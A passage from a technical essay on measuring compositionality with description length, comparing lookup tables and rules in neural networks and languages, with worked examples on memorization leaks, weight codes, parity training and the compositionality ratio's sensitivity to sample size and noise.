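The first two terms are a rule that adds one value per component. The third is a separate entry for the pair, as in the network with stored exceptions. A pair absent from training has no entry, so the model outputs f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) for it.

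This is a problem because the model can use f₁₂ even when the rule is sufficient. In one task, simple addition, each component stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4 and the correct output is the sum. The rule alone can solve it, yet training still puts part of the answer into the pair entries. Gradient descent from zero weights leads these models to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and splitting the output between features lowers that sum. If two equally strong features can each supply a value of 1, using one gives a sum of 1² = 1, while using both at half strength gives ¼ + ¼ = ½.

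Suppose each component feature has a strength of 0.4 and the pair feature 0.2, and the training set contains only pairs in which at least one number is 0. For the pair (3, 0), the model has to produce 3. The feature for 3 and the feature for the pair share this answer in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the component supplies 2 and the pair entry supplies 1. For (0, 4), the component supplies 2⅔ and the pair entry 1⅓. The model gets both training pairs exactly right. For the new pair (3, 4), it has only the component values to add, so it outputs 4⅔ instead of 7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

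In their formula, every answer on a new pair shrinks by the same factor,

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the strength of a component feature, and p is the number of values that the training set combines with every other value. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, which gives two thirds. With p = 5 the factor rises to 0.91. More training pairs help because a component's value is useful in every pair that contains the component, while a pair entry is useful only once. The leak vanishes if the features represent no pairs at all, but such a model could not learn any exceptions either. At the other extreme, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as networks with random weights and the usual hidden units become infinitely deep, their features represent only complete combinations. A model built on those features is a lookup table.

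A second failure combines a stored table with the wrong rule. In this task, a context signal determines which of two features sets the category. The hardest version leaves out of training every example in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining examples, the context alone predicts the right answer two thirds of the time. Some models learned this shortcut and memorized the other third as exceptions, which gave them perfect training scores. These models failed on all the omitted examples, where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

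Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs of images, using handwritten digits for convolutional networks and photographs for residual networks and vision transformers. Answers for new combinations were again too small by a roughly constant factor. Larger training sets mostly reduced the error, as the formula predicts. Moving two digits closer together made a convolutional network represent them more as a pair, and its answers shrank further. All three kinds of network did worse than chance on the hardest context task. The theory predicts the direction of these effects but gives no numerical bounds for deep networks. The residual networks and transformers also had not fitted their training data perfectly.

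Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, found a visible form of the same problem. They trained a decoder to draw a blurred spot at a given position in a square image, with the horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y, supplied as separate inputs. The training data included every value of x and every value of y but left out the combinations in a central region of the image.

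When given coordinates in that region, the decoder drew several spots instead of one. It had apparently combined training images with the right x and others with the right y. Liang and colleagues could approximate its output by adding two of the decoder's own images, one made with the correct x and an average of the training values of y, and the other with the correct y and an average of the training values of x. Keeping x and y separate in the input did not prevent this, because later layers mixed them again. Convolutional decoders showed the effect with several ways of encoding the coordinates, and feedforward networks behaved similarly.

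Two changes to the training made the decoder compose. The first gave each coordinate value its own two-dimensional pattern and penalized complicated patterns, which forced the network to build them from a few shared directions. Without the penalty, the network had the lowest error on the training region and the highest error outside it. The second change added images of plain stripes, each showing a single value of x or y. The number of training images needed for 90 per cent accuracy then grew in proportion to the width of the image rather than the cube of the width. The experiments show that a decoder with perfectly separated inputs can act as a table of images until the penalty or the data favour a rule. They use a toy task, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that the remedies work everywhere.

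### Codes for the weights

The weights describe the function the network computes, so compressing them is an obvious way to estimate K(f). Their uncompressed size is not a useful estimate, because the scoring network's 103,000 parameters take 3.3 million bits at 32 bits each, regardless of their values.

A *quantized code* rounds the weights to a small set of shared values and gives the common values shorter codes. If a fraction pᵢ of the weights has the i-th value, an efficient code needs an average of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per weight, plus a short list of the values. Weights that are mostly zero therefore take very few bits to describe.

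Even so, such a code usually takes more than K(f) bits. Consider the simplest form of the hand-built table for the 64-object language, which has 16 word inputs, 64 hidden units and 16 outputs. Its 1,024 input weights, 128 of them ones and the rest zeros, take about 557 bits to describe. But these weights only make the first unit detect the first sentence, the second unit the second sentence, and so on, and a short program loop could generate them. The output weights take another 557 bits, although the answers they store amount to 384. The code therefore uses about 1,100 bits to describe a 384-bit table.

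If the network instead stores a rule in which each word determines one attribute, a single layer of 16 × 16 weights with 16 ones is enough, and the quantized code describes it in about 86 bits. Specifying the rule directly takes about 32 bits: one for which position carries which attribute, and about 15 for each of the two matchings of eight words to eight values. The quantized code thus uses nearly three times as many bits as a direct description for both networks, even though both have ideal weights. It still correctly ranks the table as longer to describe than the rule.

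A *variational code* saves bits by leaving unimportant weights imprecise. Suppose the sender and the receiver of a message agree beforehand that a weight lies somewhere in an interval of width 16, with every value equally likely. If the network works equally well with any value in a smaller interval of width 1, specifying the weight costs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A weight that can take any value in the whole interval costs nothing. In general, the prior distribution α describes what the receiver expects and the posterior distribution β describes which weights are acceptable. The total length is

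KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −log₂ p(Y | X, weights) over β.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much β narrows the prior. The second is the usual penalty for errors in predicting the outputs Y from the inputs X. In principle, idle units add nothing to the description length under this code, because their weights can keep the prior distribution.

The number of bits needed to describe the weights depends heavily on the prior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of several bell curves, which many weights share and which adapts during training. Weights that cluster around a few values then take few bits to describe, much as in a quantized code. The paper proves that, for any dataset and for suitably designed transformers of increasing size, the length of the shortest code of this kind approaches that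 of the shortest possible description of a model and its errors, up to a constant. But the proof shows only that good weights exist, and training may never find them.

### A rule that takes 870 bits and training that finds 2.8 million

Shaw and colleagues tested this on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A short rule solves it for strings of any length by reading through the string and flipping a stored bit at each 1. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They trained some transformers from random weights and also used a compiler to translate the rule into transformer weights.

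| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for training errors | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational code length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

All three networks fit the training strings, but only the hand-built one works on longer strings, where guessing would be right about half the time. Its description is also about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network that started from random weights. The correct solution therefore scores far better on the objective, but gradient descent fails to find it.

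Each training string has a one-bit answer, so a plain list of all the answers takes at most 100,000 bits. The weight code takes 2.8 million bits, at least 28 times as many, so its length does not measure the size of a memorized table. The network's poor accuracy on longer strings shows that it did not learn the general rule, but most of the code length must come from weights that the optimizer left in a form that takes more bits to describe than necessary.

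A network that has learned the correct function can also be assigned too long a description. To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to copy four binary digits, a task with only 16 possible inputs. Hand-chosen weights solved it with a total description length of 99 bits. The best training run from random weights also gave the right answer for every input, but its total was 337 bits, including 224 for the weights and 112 for imperfect confidence in the answers. The hand-chosen weights fell into several tight clusters, whereas training had merged the prior into one broad hump, so every weight took many bits to specify. For a task this small, a list is shorter than either network's description, since the four-digit answers to all 16 inputs take only 64 bits.

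The choice of optimizer also affects the number of bits. On parity, Shaw and colleagues replaced Adam, the standard optimizer they had used, with plain stochastic gradient descent, keeping the architecture, data and objective the same. The weights then took slightly fewer bits, 2.4 million, but the errors on the training set rose from 240 bits to 158,000, and accuracy on longer strings was no better than guessing. Both totals were far above the 870 bits known to suffice.

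The code length of trained weights is an upper bound on K(f), but it can be extremely loose. A long code is therefore weak evidence of a table, because a rule stored in badly organized weights can take just as many bits. A short code is much more informative, because weights that take 870 bits to describe cannot contain 100,000 arbitrary one-bit answers. If they reproduce that many answers without error, they must encode a pattern in the answers.

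### Small weights and short programs

Most training methods do not compute a code length. They commonly use *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours networks with a small *norm*, a measure of the weights' overall size. Researchers disagree about whether this also favours short programs.

Evidence against penalizing the norm of the weights comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. According to Shaw and colleagues, Abudy and colleagues (2025) started such networks from weights that solved algorithmic tasks perfectly and found that norm penalties pushed them away from those solutions, while a penalty on description length did not. Abudy and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, so a simple value such as 1/2 can have a shorter description than a smaller but more complicated one such as 237/1,000. Gradient descent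 cannot optimize this length directly because the length does not change smoothly as a weight changes.

In favour of small norms, Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a precise link between the two quantities. If every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ, then the smallest norm of a network that computes f satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

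θ is the list of weights, and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p, where p is at least 1. ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. If the shortest program for a function is a million bits long, the left-hand side would be roughly 50,000, which could be 50,000 weights of size δ.

The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight contributes at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. A program can list these weights, and most of its length goes to recording their positions, each of which takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the number of non-zero weights. Conversely, the positions can store information, and Musat constructs a network that encodes a program in them and then runs it. A large table of arbitrary answers must therefore have a larger minimum norm than a short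 rule.

The fixed step helps explain why this theorem can coexist with the memorization leak, in which minimizing the norm favoured a partial table. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models have a fixed set of features and real-valued weights, so they can spread an answer over many tiny weights while adding little to the norm. In Musat's networks, a nonzero weight must be at least δ in size. The theorem also compares networks that compute the same function on all inputs, whereas the leak arises when several functions agree on the training data and training selects one.

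Musat extends the result to training with weight decay, but only for the best possible weights and a penalty of the right strength. The theorem does not show whether gradient descent reaches those weights. It also requires a *looped* network, one that applies the same layer repeatedly with a memory that can grow without limit, so that it can run any program. The network used to score the 64-object language has a fixed number of layers and no such memory, so the theorem does not apply to it. Even for a network that meets the conditions, a result that holds in the limit of very long programs gives little guidance about a table of 384 bits.

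## What a table costs as the number of combinations grows

The 64-object language from the previous section needs a table of only 384 bits because it has so few combinations. With more attributes or values, both the table and the rule get longer, but at very different rates. For one-to-one codes, counting gives both rates exactly.

### Counting one-to-one codes

If objects have M attributes with V possible values each, and sentences have M positions that each hold one of V words, there are V^M objects and V^M sentences. A one-to-one code gives every object its own sentence. The first object can take any of the V^M sentences, the next any of the remaining V^M − 1, and so on, so there are (V^M)! codes. If a sender and a receiver share a numbered list of these codes, the sender can specify one with log₂((V^M)!) bits.

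Compositional codes are far fewer. Ren and colleagues, who proved that such codes have low Kolmogorov complexity, call a code compositional if each position always stands for the same attribute and each word in that position always stands for the same value. There are M! ways to match positions with attributes, and V! ways to match words with values at each of the M positions. Specifying one compositional code therefore takes log₂(M!) + M·log₂(V!) bits.

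| Values (V) | Attributes (M) | Objects | Arbitrary code, bits | Compositional code, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 93.1 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 296 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 8,529 | 68.0 |

The 64-object entry is 296 bits rather than 384 because a one-to-one code never uses a sentence twice, so each row of the table leaves fewer options for the next.

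The difference between the last two columns also measures how rare compositional codes are. One in three codes for four objects is compositional, compared with one in 840 for eight objects and fewer than one in 2^8,461 for a thousand.

A particular arbitrary code might have a shorter program, but nearly all need about as many bits as the table above indicates. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the codes for 64 objects can have a program shorter than 286 bits.

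The published proof by Ren and colleagues contains a slip. It describes a compositional code by M lists of V words each, plus one list that matches positions to attributes, but its bound of V·log₂V + M·log₂M bits covers only one of the word lists. For ten values and three attributes, this bound is 38 bits, which is too few to distinguish 2^68 compositional codes. Multiplying the first term by M corrects it to 104 bits. The proof's bound for an arbitrary code, V^M·M·log₂V, is nearly 10,000 bits in the same case, so the conclusion still holds. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* repeats the slip but states the result more cautiously, as a comparison of upper bounds.

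The definition is also strict. Ren and colleagues call every one-to-one code that fails it holistic, including some very regular ones. Suppose we number eight colours and eight shapes from 0 to 7, let the first word give the colour, and let the second give the colour plus the shape, subtracting 8 if the sum exceeds 7. A one-line program can produce this code, but it counts as holistic because the second word depends on both attributes. This doesn't affect the counting argument, which is about typical holistic codes, because this code is very unusual.

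Some codes fall between a full rule and a full table, as Ren and colleagues point out. With three attributes of ten values each, a code might give one attribute its own position and store the other two in an arbitrary table of 100 pairs. That takes about 550 bits, compared with 68 for a full rule and 8,529 for a full table.

### When the gap is too small to matter

The compositional column leaves out the instructions for turning the chosen matchings into a working code. In an ordinary programming language, these might take a few dozen characters, or a few hundred bits. They are part of the additive constant ignored in Kolmogorov complexity, and that constant can easily be larger than the gap. With four objects, the gap is 1.6 bits, so changing the programming language could reverse the order of any two codes. With 64 objects, it is 264 bits, or 33 typed characters, which may still be too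 small to outweigh the instructions. Only the gap in the last row, at more than a thousand characters, is comfortably larger than the instructions.

A worked example by Ren and colleagues shows how easily a small difference in code length can nearly disappear. They write out two codes for blue and red circles and boxes as lists of rules. The compositional code has five rules and takes 43 characters, while the holistic code has four rules and takes 56. The difference comes mostly from the English words, because the holistic list spells out "blue", "red", "circle" and "box" twice each. If we replace each word with a single letter, the totals become 31 and 32 characters, even though the codes are otherwise the same.

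A researcher can still compare codes for four objects by fixing one description language in advance, but the result then depends partly on which language they chose.

### Tables of vectors

The semantics functions in the compositionality ratio return vectors, and there the count is simpler. Let each vector have D coordinates of b bits each. A table with an answer for every sentence takes

V^M × D × b bits.

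The M × V pieces of a joining rule hold D/M coordinates each, so they take

M × V × (D/M) × b = V × D × b bits.

The table is V^(M−1) times as long as the list of pieces. In the colour-shape example this factor is 2, which matches the 48 bits found for the table and the 24 found for the list.

Wide vectors also reduce the problem of the additive constant. If the four colour-shape vectors had 1,000 coordinates of eight bits each, the table would take 32,000 bits and the pieces 16,000. The table would still be only twice as long, but no reasonable change of programming language could close a gap of 16,000 bits. An example with few combinations can therefore be large enough for Kolmogorov complexity to be meaningful if each answer contains enough information.

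### Only the sentences that occur

The exponential growth that Elmoznino and colleagues describe applies to a table that covers every possible sentence. But K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that prints the N vectors in the sample, and that program doesn't need rows for sentences outside the sample. For those sentences, f can return zeros, or anything else that takes few bits to specify, without changing the output.

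The program also doesn't need to store the sentences next to their answers. It already has W, so it can number the distinct sentences in order of first appearance and store one vector for each. The table then has at most min(N, V^M) rows, because repeated sentences share a row.

When all S = V^M sentences are equally likely, a sample of N contains on average S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^N) different ones. For a sample of 1,000 and a vocabulary of ten words, this gives:

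| Words per sentence | Possible sentences | Rows the sample needs | Pieces in a joining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 632 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 952 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | just under 1,000 | 60 |

With up to two words, the sample contains almost every possible sentence, and the table grows as fast as the number of combinations. With four or more, the table hardly grows because almost every vector already has its own row, making the table little more than a copy of the data. It can grow further only if the researcher collects more samples.

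A table's description length therefore grows exponentially with sentence length only if the sample is large enough to include most of the possible sentences. For six-word sentences from a vocabulary of ten, that takes millions of vectors. With a smaller sample, the size of the dataset limits the table's description length, and making the sentences longer does not increase it.

The pieces of a rule appear in the data much sooner than the rows of a table. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, calculated how soon. Suppose a training set contains a randomly chosen fraction p of all V^M combinations. The probability that some value of some attribute never appears in it is at most

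M × V × (1 − 1/V)^(p × V^M).

With three attributes of ten values each and a tenth of the combinations sampled, the chance that some value never appears is at most 30 × 0.9^100, or less than one in a thousand. A hundred examples are therefore almost certain to show every piece of the rule, although they leave out 900 of the table's 1,000 rows.

Elberg and colleagues extend the bound to combinations of several values, which matters for rules where attributes interact. This example has 300 possible pairs of values. A training set of 900 combinations has at most a 3.5 per cent chance of missing any of these pairs, but a set of 100 will almost certainly miss many. The theorem concerns only what the data contain. Elberg and colleagues assume, without proof, that a learner that has seen all the relevant combinations can work out the rest.

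### Groups of words that share an entry

Elmoznino and colleagues tested their definition on synthetic vectors. They drew 1,000 random sentences of 16 words from a vocabulary of ten and gave each sentence a vector of 64 coordinates. To build a vector, their program cuts the sentence into groups of q consecutive words, looks up each group in a table of random entries shared by all positions, joins the entries and adds a little noise. The vectors range from a word-by-word rule at q = 1, where each word has its own meaning, to a complete table at q = 16, where only whole sentences have meanings.

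The table has V^q rows, each with D × q/M numbers. The third column below gives its full size, and the last column gives the average amount of it that 1,000 sentences use.

| Words per group (q) | Rows in the full table | Numbers in the full table | Numbers the sample uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | about 53,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 3.2 billion | about 64,000 |
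| 16 | 10^16 | 6.4 × 10^17 | 64,000 |

Elmoznino and colleagues report that C(Z) falls as the groups get longer, and they explain this by the exponential growth of K(f). However, the K(f) in their calculation is the length of the full table that generated the data, not the length of the shortest program for the sample. The two lengths are the same for groups of one or two words, but at four words the full table contains 160,000 numbers, while Z contains only 64,000. A program that listed Z would therefore be shorter than the semantics function in the calculation.

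The direction of the experiment's result is still correct. The part of the table that the sample needs grows from 40 numbers to 64,000, so a function that reads whole sentences does need far more numbers than one that reads words. But this count levels off at the size of the data, whereas in the published formula it grows without limit. For long groups, the formula therefore gives a lower score than the definition would.

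In other runs, Elmoznino and colleagues kept q at 1 and varied the language. C(Z) rose with sentence length for two reasons. The vectors kept their 64 coordinates, so each word supplied fewer of them, and the table shrank from 640 numbers for one-word sentences to 10 for 64-word sentences. The bits needed to state the sentences also increased, from about 3,300 to 213,000. Widening the vectors lowered C(Z) because it enlarged the table while the sentences stayed the same.

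C(Z) first rose and then fell as the vocabulary grew, and it peaked at a larger vocabulary when sentences were longer. The formula explains both findings. Each sentence takes M × log₂V bits, which grows slowly with V, while the table grows in direct proportion to V and eventually outweighs the sentences. Without noise, the best vocabulary would have three words at any sentence length. Noise adds a fixed number of correction bits to the denominator, so a small table makes little difference to the total. Longer sentences have smaller table entries, so the vocabulary can grow further before the table adds much to the total.

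These runs varied the length of a word-by-word rule, so they provide no evidence about arbitrary mappings. Only the runs with longer groups provide such evidence.

### Languages that have to be learned

Researchers who study how languages evolve compared tables and rules by description length more than twenty years before the compositionality ratio. They use *iterated learning*, in which each simulated learner works out a language from sentences the previous speaker produced for some meanings, then produces sentences for the next learner. In Brighton's *Compositionality, Linguistic Evolution, and Induction by Minimum Description Length*, each learner adopts the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the sentences it has heard.

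Brighton illustrates compositional and holistic languages with three features that have two values each. These make eight meanings, and Brighton shows the learner's sentences for six of them. In the compositional language, "a" or "b" gives the first feature, "c" or "d" the second, and "e" or "f" the third, so the six sentences include "ace", "adf" and "bce". In the holistic language, the same six meanings have unrelated names such as "ppold", "monkey" and "q".

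A list of the holistic names takes 23 letters. The compositional sentences have 18 letters in total, but a learner who notices the pattern needs only six, plus the instruction to join them. The learner can also use the pattern to form the two sentences they have not heard, "bcf" and "bde". A learner of the holistic language has to invent names for those two meanings, and the original names are lost.

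The saving depends on the learner hearing the same parts more than once. If the learner hears only "adf" and "bce", which have no feature value in common, the list takes six letters and the rule takes six letters plus its joining instruction. Description length then gives no reason to prefer the rule, even though the language is perfectly compositional.

Brighton (2001), in *The Survival of the Smallest*, found that compositional languages were most likely to arise when the space of meanings was complex and learners heard only a small part of the language. Complexity matters because the gap in length between table and rule grows with the number of combinations. Sparse data favour the table by keeping it short, but they also leave it without entries for most meanings. The missing entries are decisive in iterated learning, because speakers must express meanings they never heard expressed. *Compositional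 syntax from cultural transmission* (2002) reached a similar conclusion by using a mathematical model to map the conditions that produce compositional languages, and it attributed the pressure towards them to sparse exposure.

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) modelled the smallest interesting case, with four meanings and four signals. If several meanings may share a signal, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible languages. Four of these use one signal for everything, and specifying one of them takes two bits, compared with three for a compositional code. A preference for short descriptions alone therefore favours a language that cannot distinguish between meanings. In the model, compositional languages became dominant when learners preferred short descriptions and speakers also had to make themselves understood. The numerator of the compositionality ratio serves the same purpose as the need to be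 understood. The 1.6-bit gap between the two kinds of one-to-one code could affect the results only because the model used one fixed description language.

Elberg and colleagues worked at the other extreme, training pairs of neural networks to develop codes. One network describes an image in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15, and the other reconstructs the image from the description. One of their datasets shows coloured shapes that vary in six attributes, with 480,000 combinations. Giving every combination its own arbitrary message would take about 19 million bits. A compositional code that uses one position per attribute and fills the other four with fixed symbols would take about 216 bits.

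Training did not produce anything close to that short code. Elberg and colleagues measured the correlation between how much two messages differ and how much the objects they describe differ. This correlation would be 1 for the 216-bit code, but it was 0.24 after ordinary training. Iterated learning, combined with pressure to reconstruct the image early and to keep messages distinct, raised it to 0.29.

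## When the compositionality ratio charges for the table

The arbitrary column of the colour-shape example scored about 43 on a thousand samples, because its table took far fewer bits than the sentences. A much longer table can also score well if the sample is large enough. The program states the language and the semantics function only once, however many vectors follow. But every additional vector needs its own sentence and, if the vectors are noisy, its own correction. If a sentence takes s bits and a correction takes e bits, a sample of N vectors has the ratio

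C(Z) = 1 + [ K(p_w) + N·s ] / [ K(f) + N·e ].

A table makes K(f) large, which lowers the score. But K(f) stops growing once the table has a row for every sentence, while N·s keeps growing, so the table's length matters less the more often a sample repeats the same sentences.

### Sixty-four sentences, sampled repeatedly

This example uses two-word sentences from a vocabulary of eight words, and each of the 64 sentences has a vector of 16 coordinates. Elmoznino and colleagues published formulas for every term of the ratio in synthetic data of this kind. The scores below are calculated from those formulas and are not reported in the paper. The stored numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and rounded to the nearest hundredth, so each takes about 8.69 bits.

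In the holistic version, every sentence has its own random vector, so the table holds 64 × 16 = 1,024 numbers, or about 8,900 bits. In the compositional version, every word has a random piece of eight coordinates, and f joins the two pieces. As in the published experiments, a word has the same piece in either position, so f stores only 8 × 8 = 64 numbers, or about 556 bits. A sentence takes six bits in both versions. The calculation leaves out another four bits for the language.

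Without noise, the scores are:

| Samples (N) | Sentence bits | Holistic mapping | Compositional mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 384 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1.67 | 11.8 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 7.7 | 109 |
| 100,000 | 600,000 | 68 | 1,080 |

The formulas count all 64 rows of the table from the start. A random sample of 64 contains only about 41 different sentences, and counting only those rows would raise the first holistic score from 1.04 to 1.07. Samples of 1,000 or more contain every sentence, so the correction disappears.

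With 64 samples, the holistic mapping scores close to 1, which fits the paper's description of lookup tables as "extremely low" in compositionality. With 100,000 samples, it scores 68, although the mapping is just as arbitrary. The score passes 2 at about 1,480 samples, when each sentence has occurred about 23 times, which is the length of a vector (139 bits) divided by the length of a sentence (six bits). Wider vectors therefore delay the effect. With 1,000 coordinates instead of 16, each sentence would have to occur about 1,450 times before the score passed 2.

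The high score reflects real compression. Writing out 100,000 vectors in full would take 13.9 million bits, while the table and the sentences together take about 609,000. But the words inside the sentences contribute nothing to this saving.

The numerator is supposed to measure how much a representation can express, but K(Z) is the length of a description of one particular sample. The thousandth copy of a vector adds six bits to that description without letting the representation express anything more.

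One-word sentences show the same problem more plainly. Elmoznino and colleagues note that nobody is tempted to call a representation compositional if its sentences have only one word. Suppose a language has 64 words, each a complete sentence with its own random vector. A sentence still takes six bits and the table still takes 8,900, so this language, which has no parts to combine, gets the same scores as in the holistic column, including the 68.

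In the paper's experiment on sentence length, one-word sentences received the lowest scores, as intended. The formulas give a score of about 1.02 for that case, but would give 1.60 without the noise. The low score therefore comes mostly from the noise, which any language for these vectors would have to correct.

### Comparing a table with a rule

On samples of equal size, the rule always scores higher than the table in this example, because both mappings need the same number of bits for the sentences and the rule has the shorter f. Without noise, the rule's score exceeds 1 by 16 times as much as the table's at every N, because the table is 16 times as long as the rule. Any row above is therefore enough to tell which of these two mappings is more compositional.

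Unequal sample sizes can reverse that result. The holistic mapping's table is 16 times as long, but having 16 times as many samples exactly offsets this, so the holistic mapping with 1,024 samples ties with the compositional one with 64. With 10,000 samples, the holistic mapping scores 7.7, compared with 1.69 for the compositional one.

Even with equal sample sizes, the ratio can rank an arbitrary mapping above a perfectly regular one if their vectors differ in width. Suppose a second representation uses the same 64 sentences and the same joining rule, but its vectors have 2,000 coordinates. Its word pieces take about 69,500 bits, and with 10,000 samples it scores 1.86. The arbitrary table for 16-coordinate vectors scores 7.7 with the same number of samples. Elmoznino and colleagues want wider vectors to lower the score, because the extra content lies in the individual words rather than in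 their combinations.

### Noise hides the difference

Brain recordings and network activations rarely repeat exactly. In their synthetic data, Elmoznino and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the spread of the stored numbers. Correcting it takes about 2.05 bits per coordinate, or 32.8 bits for a vector with 16 coordinates. The same formulas then give much lower scores:

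| Samples (N) | Holistic mapping | Compositional mapping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.035 | 1.145 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 1.144 | 1.180 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 1.178 | 1.183 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 1.183 | 1.183 | less than 0.001 |

The scores now approach a ceiling of 1 + s/e = 1 + 6/32.8 ≈ 1.183. This ceiling does not depend on the semantics function, so even a function of zero length could not exceed it. With 10,000 samples, the corrections take about 328,000 bits, compared with 8,900 for the table and 556 for the word pieces. The denominator still includes the whole table, but the table's effect on the score is now too small to see.

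The corrections become larger than the table after only about 270 samples, when each sentence has occurred about four times. In these formulas, the difference between the two scores is greatest at about 68 samples, or roughly one per sentence, and every sample after that makes the table harder to detect.

Near the ceiling, small errors can reverse the ranking. With 10,000 samples, the two denominators differ by about 2.5 per cent, so an estimator that overstated the rule's code length by 3 per cent would rank the mappings in the wrong order. The parity experiments showed that code lengths for trained networks can be too long by far more than that. A real difference in noise can also reverse the ranking, since the rule scores lower if its noise has a standard deviation 4 per cent larger than the table's.

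The ceiling also depends on how finely the researcher rounds the coordinates. Rounding to thousandths instead of hundredths lengthens a correction to about 5.4 bits per coordinate, because the program must encode another digit of noise. The ceiling then falls to 1.07, although the vectors, sentences and rule are unchanged.

The published experiments on word-by-word rules score close to their maximum. With the default settings, the sentences take about 53,000 bits, the noise 131,000 and the word pieces 348. The score is 1.405, and removing the semantics function from the calculation would raise it only to 1.406.

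Noise arguably should lower the score, because the definition is meant to give low scores to representations that words describe poorly, such as smooth, continuous ones. A ceiling of 1.18 correctly indicates that most of the information in these noisy vectors lies outside the sentences. But a low score then has at least two possible causes, an arbitrary mapping and noisy vectors, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

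### From unseen sentences to repeated ones

How well the ratio detects a table depends mainly on how N compares with the number of possible sentences, S. The ratio works best when S is so large that most sentences never occur. Suppose the sentences in the example have eight words instead of two, giving about 16.8 million possible sentences. In a sample of 10,000, nearly every sentence is different, so a table needs a new row for almost every vector. Each row takes 139 bits and each sentence takes 24, so a program that uses the table scores about 1.17, and adding samples hardly changes this score.

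The definition gives an even lower score, because it uses the shortest program. The sentences in this sample barely shorten the program, so the shortest one can replace them with the same one-word sentence for every vector and write out the coordinates as corrections to a single bell curve. This makes C(Z) equal to 1, the lowest possible score. On the same sample, the joining rule scores about 1,730 without noise and 1.73 with it. The table scores 1 either way, so the difference is easy to see even in noisy data.

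The sample also barely covers the lowest-scoring tables in the synthetic experiments, which treat all 16 words as one group. Their low scores are therefore good evidence about barely covered tables, but they provide no evidence about small tables that the sample uses repeatedly.

When N is close to S, the sample contains many of the table's rows but does not yet repeat them often. Completing the table is an instance of the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as a simple model of learning a task with several distinct concepts. The average number of draws for a set of n is n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). For 64 sentences, this is about 304 samples. All eight word pieces in the joining rule appear after only about 11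 sentences on average, since each sentence contains two words.

When N is much larger than S, nearly every sample repeats an earlier sentence. In noise-free data, the score of any finished table then rises in proportion to N. Elmoznino and colleagues used data of this kind in the experiment with 64 objects, taking 50 sentences from the speaker for each object, or 3,200 in total. The 384-bit table for these objects therefore comes to only 0.12 bits per sample, although the numerator in that experiment includes each object only once.

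If the data are noisy, the scores level off instead of rising. Corrections can make up most of the denominator before the table is complete. In the two-word example, the corrections outgrow the full table at about 270 samples, slightly fewer than the average number needed for every sentence to appear. With more noise, this would happen sooner.

### Fixing the sample size

The simplest defence of the ratio is to require the same N in every comparison, a condition most of the published evidence meets. The synthetic experiments all use 1,000 samples, and the natural-language comparison uses the same 414,010 image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese. For the natural languages, Elmoznino and colleagues assume that K(Z) is equal for all five, set German's score to 1 and report only relative values. The repeated-sample problem does not undermine such a comparison, because few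 captions recur and every language has the same number of captions.

The defence is weaker when the representations differ in other ways. As the examples above show, a difference in the vectors' width or noise can make a rule score lower than a table even when N is equal. Fixing N makes the comparison repeatable, but the value chosen can determine which scores higher. Suppose the rule's noise has a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than the table's. The rule has a shorter f but longer corrections, so it scores higher than the table with fewer than about 3,800 samples and lower with more.

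Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found the same kind of reversal in an older use of description length, which compares how easy a task is to learn from different representations. In their constructed example, the task is to compute the parity of certain digits in a binary string. One representation is a noisy copy of the answer, which is useful immediately but never fully reliable. The other is the string itself, from which a learner can work out the exact rule after seeing enough examples. The noisy copy therefore ranks higher on small datasets, but the string overtakes it as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues also saw rankings change with dataset size on real data, and they warn against choosing a representation by comparing candidates at an arbitrary dataset size.

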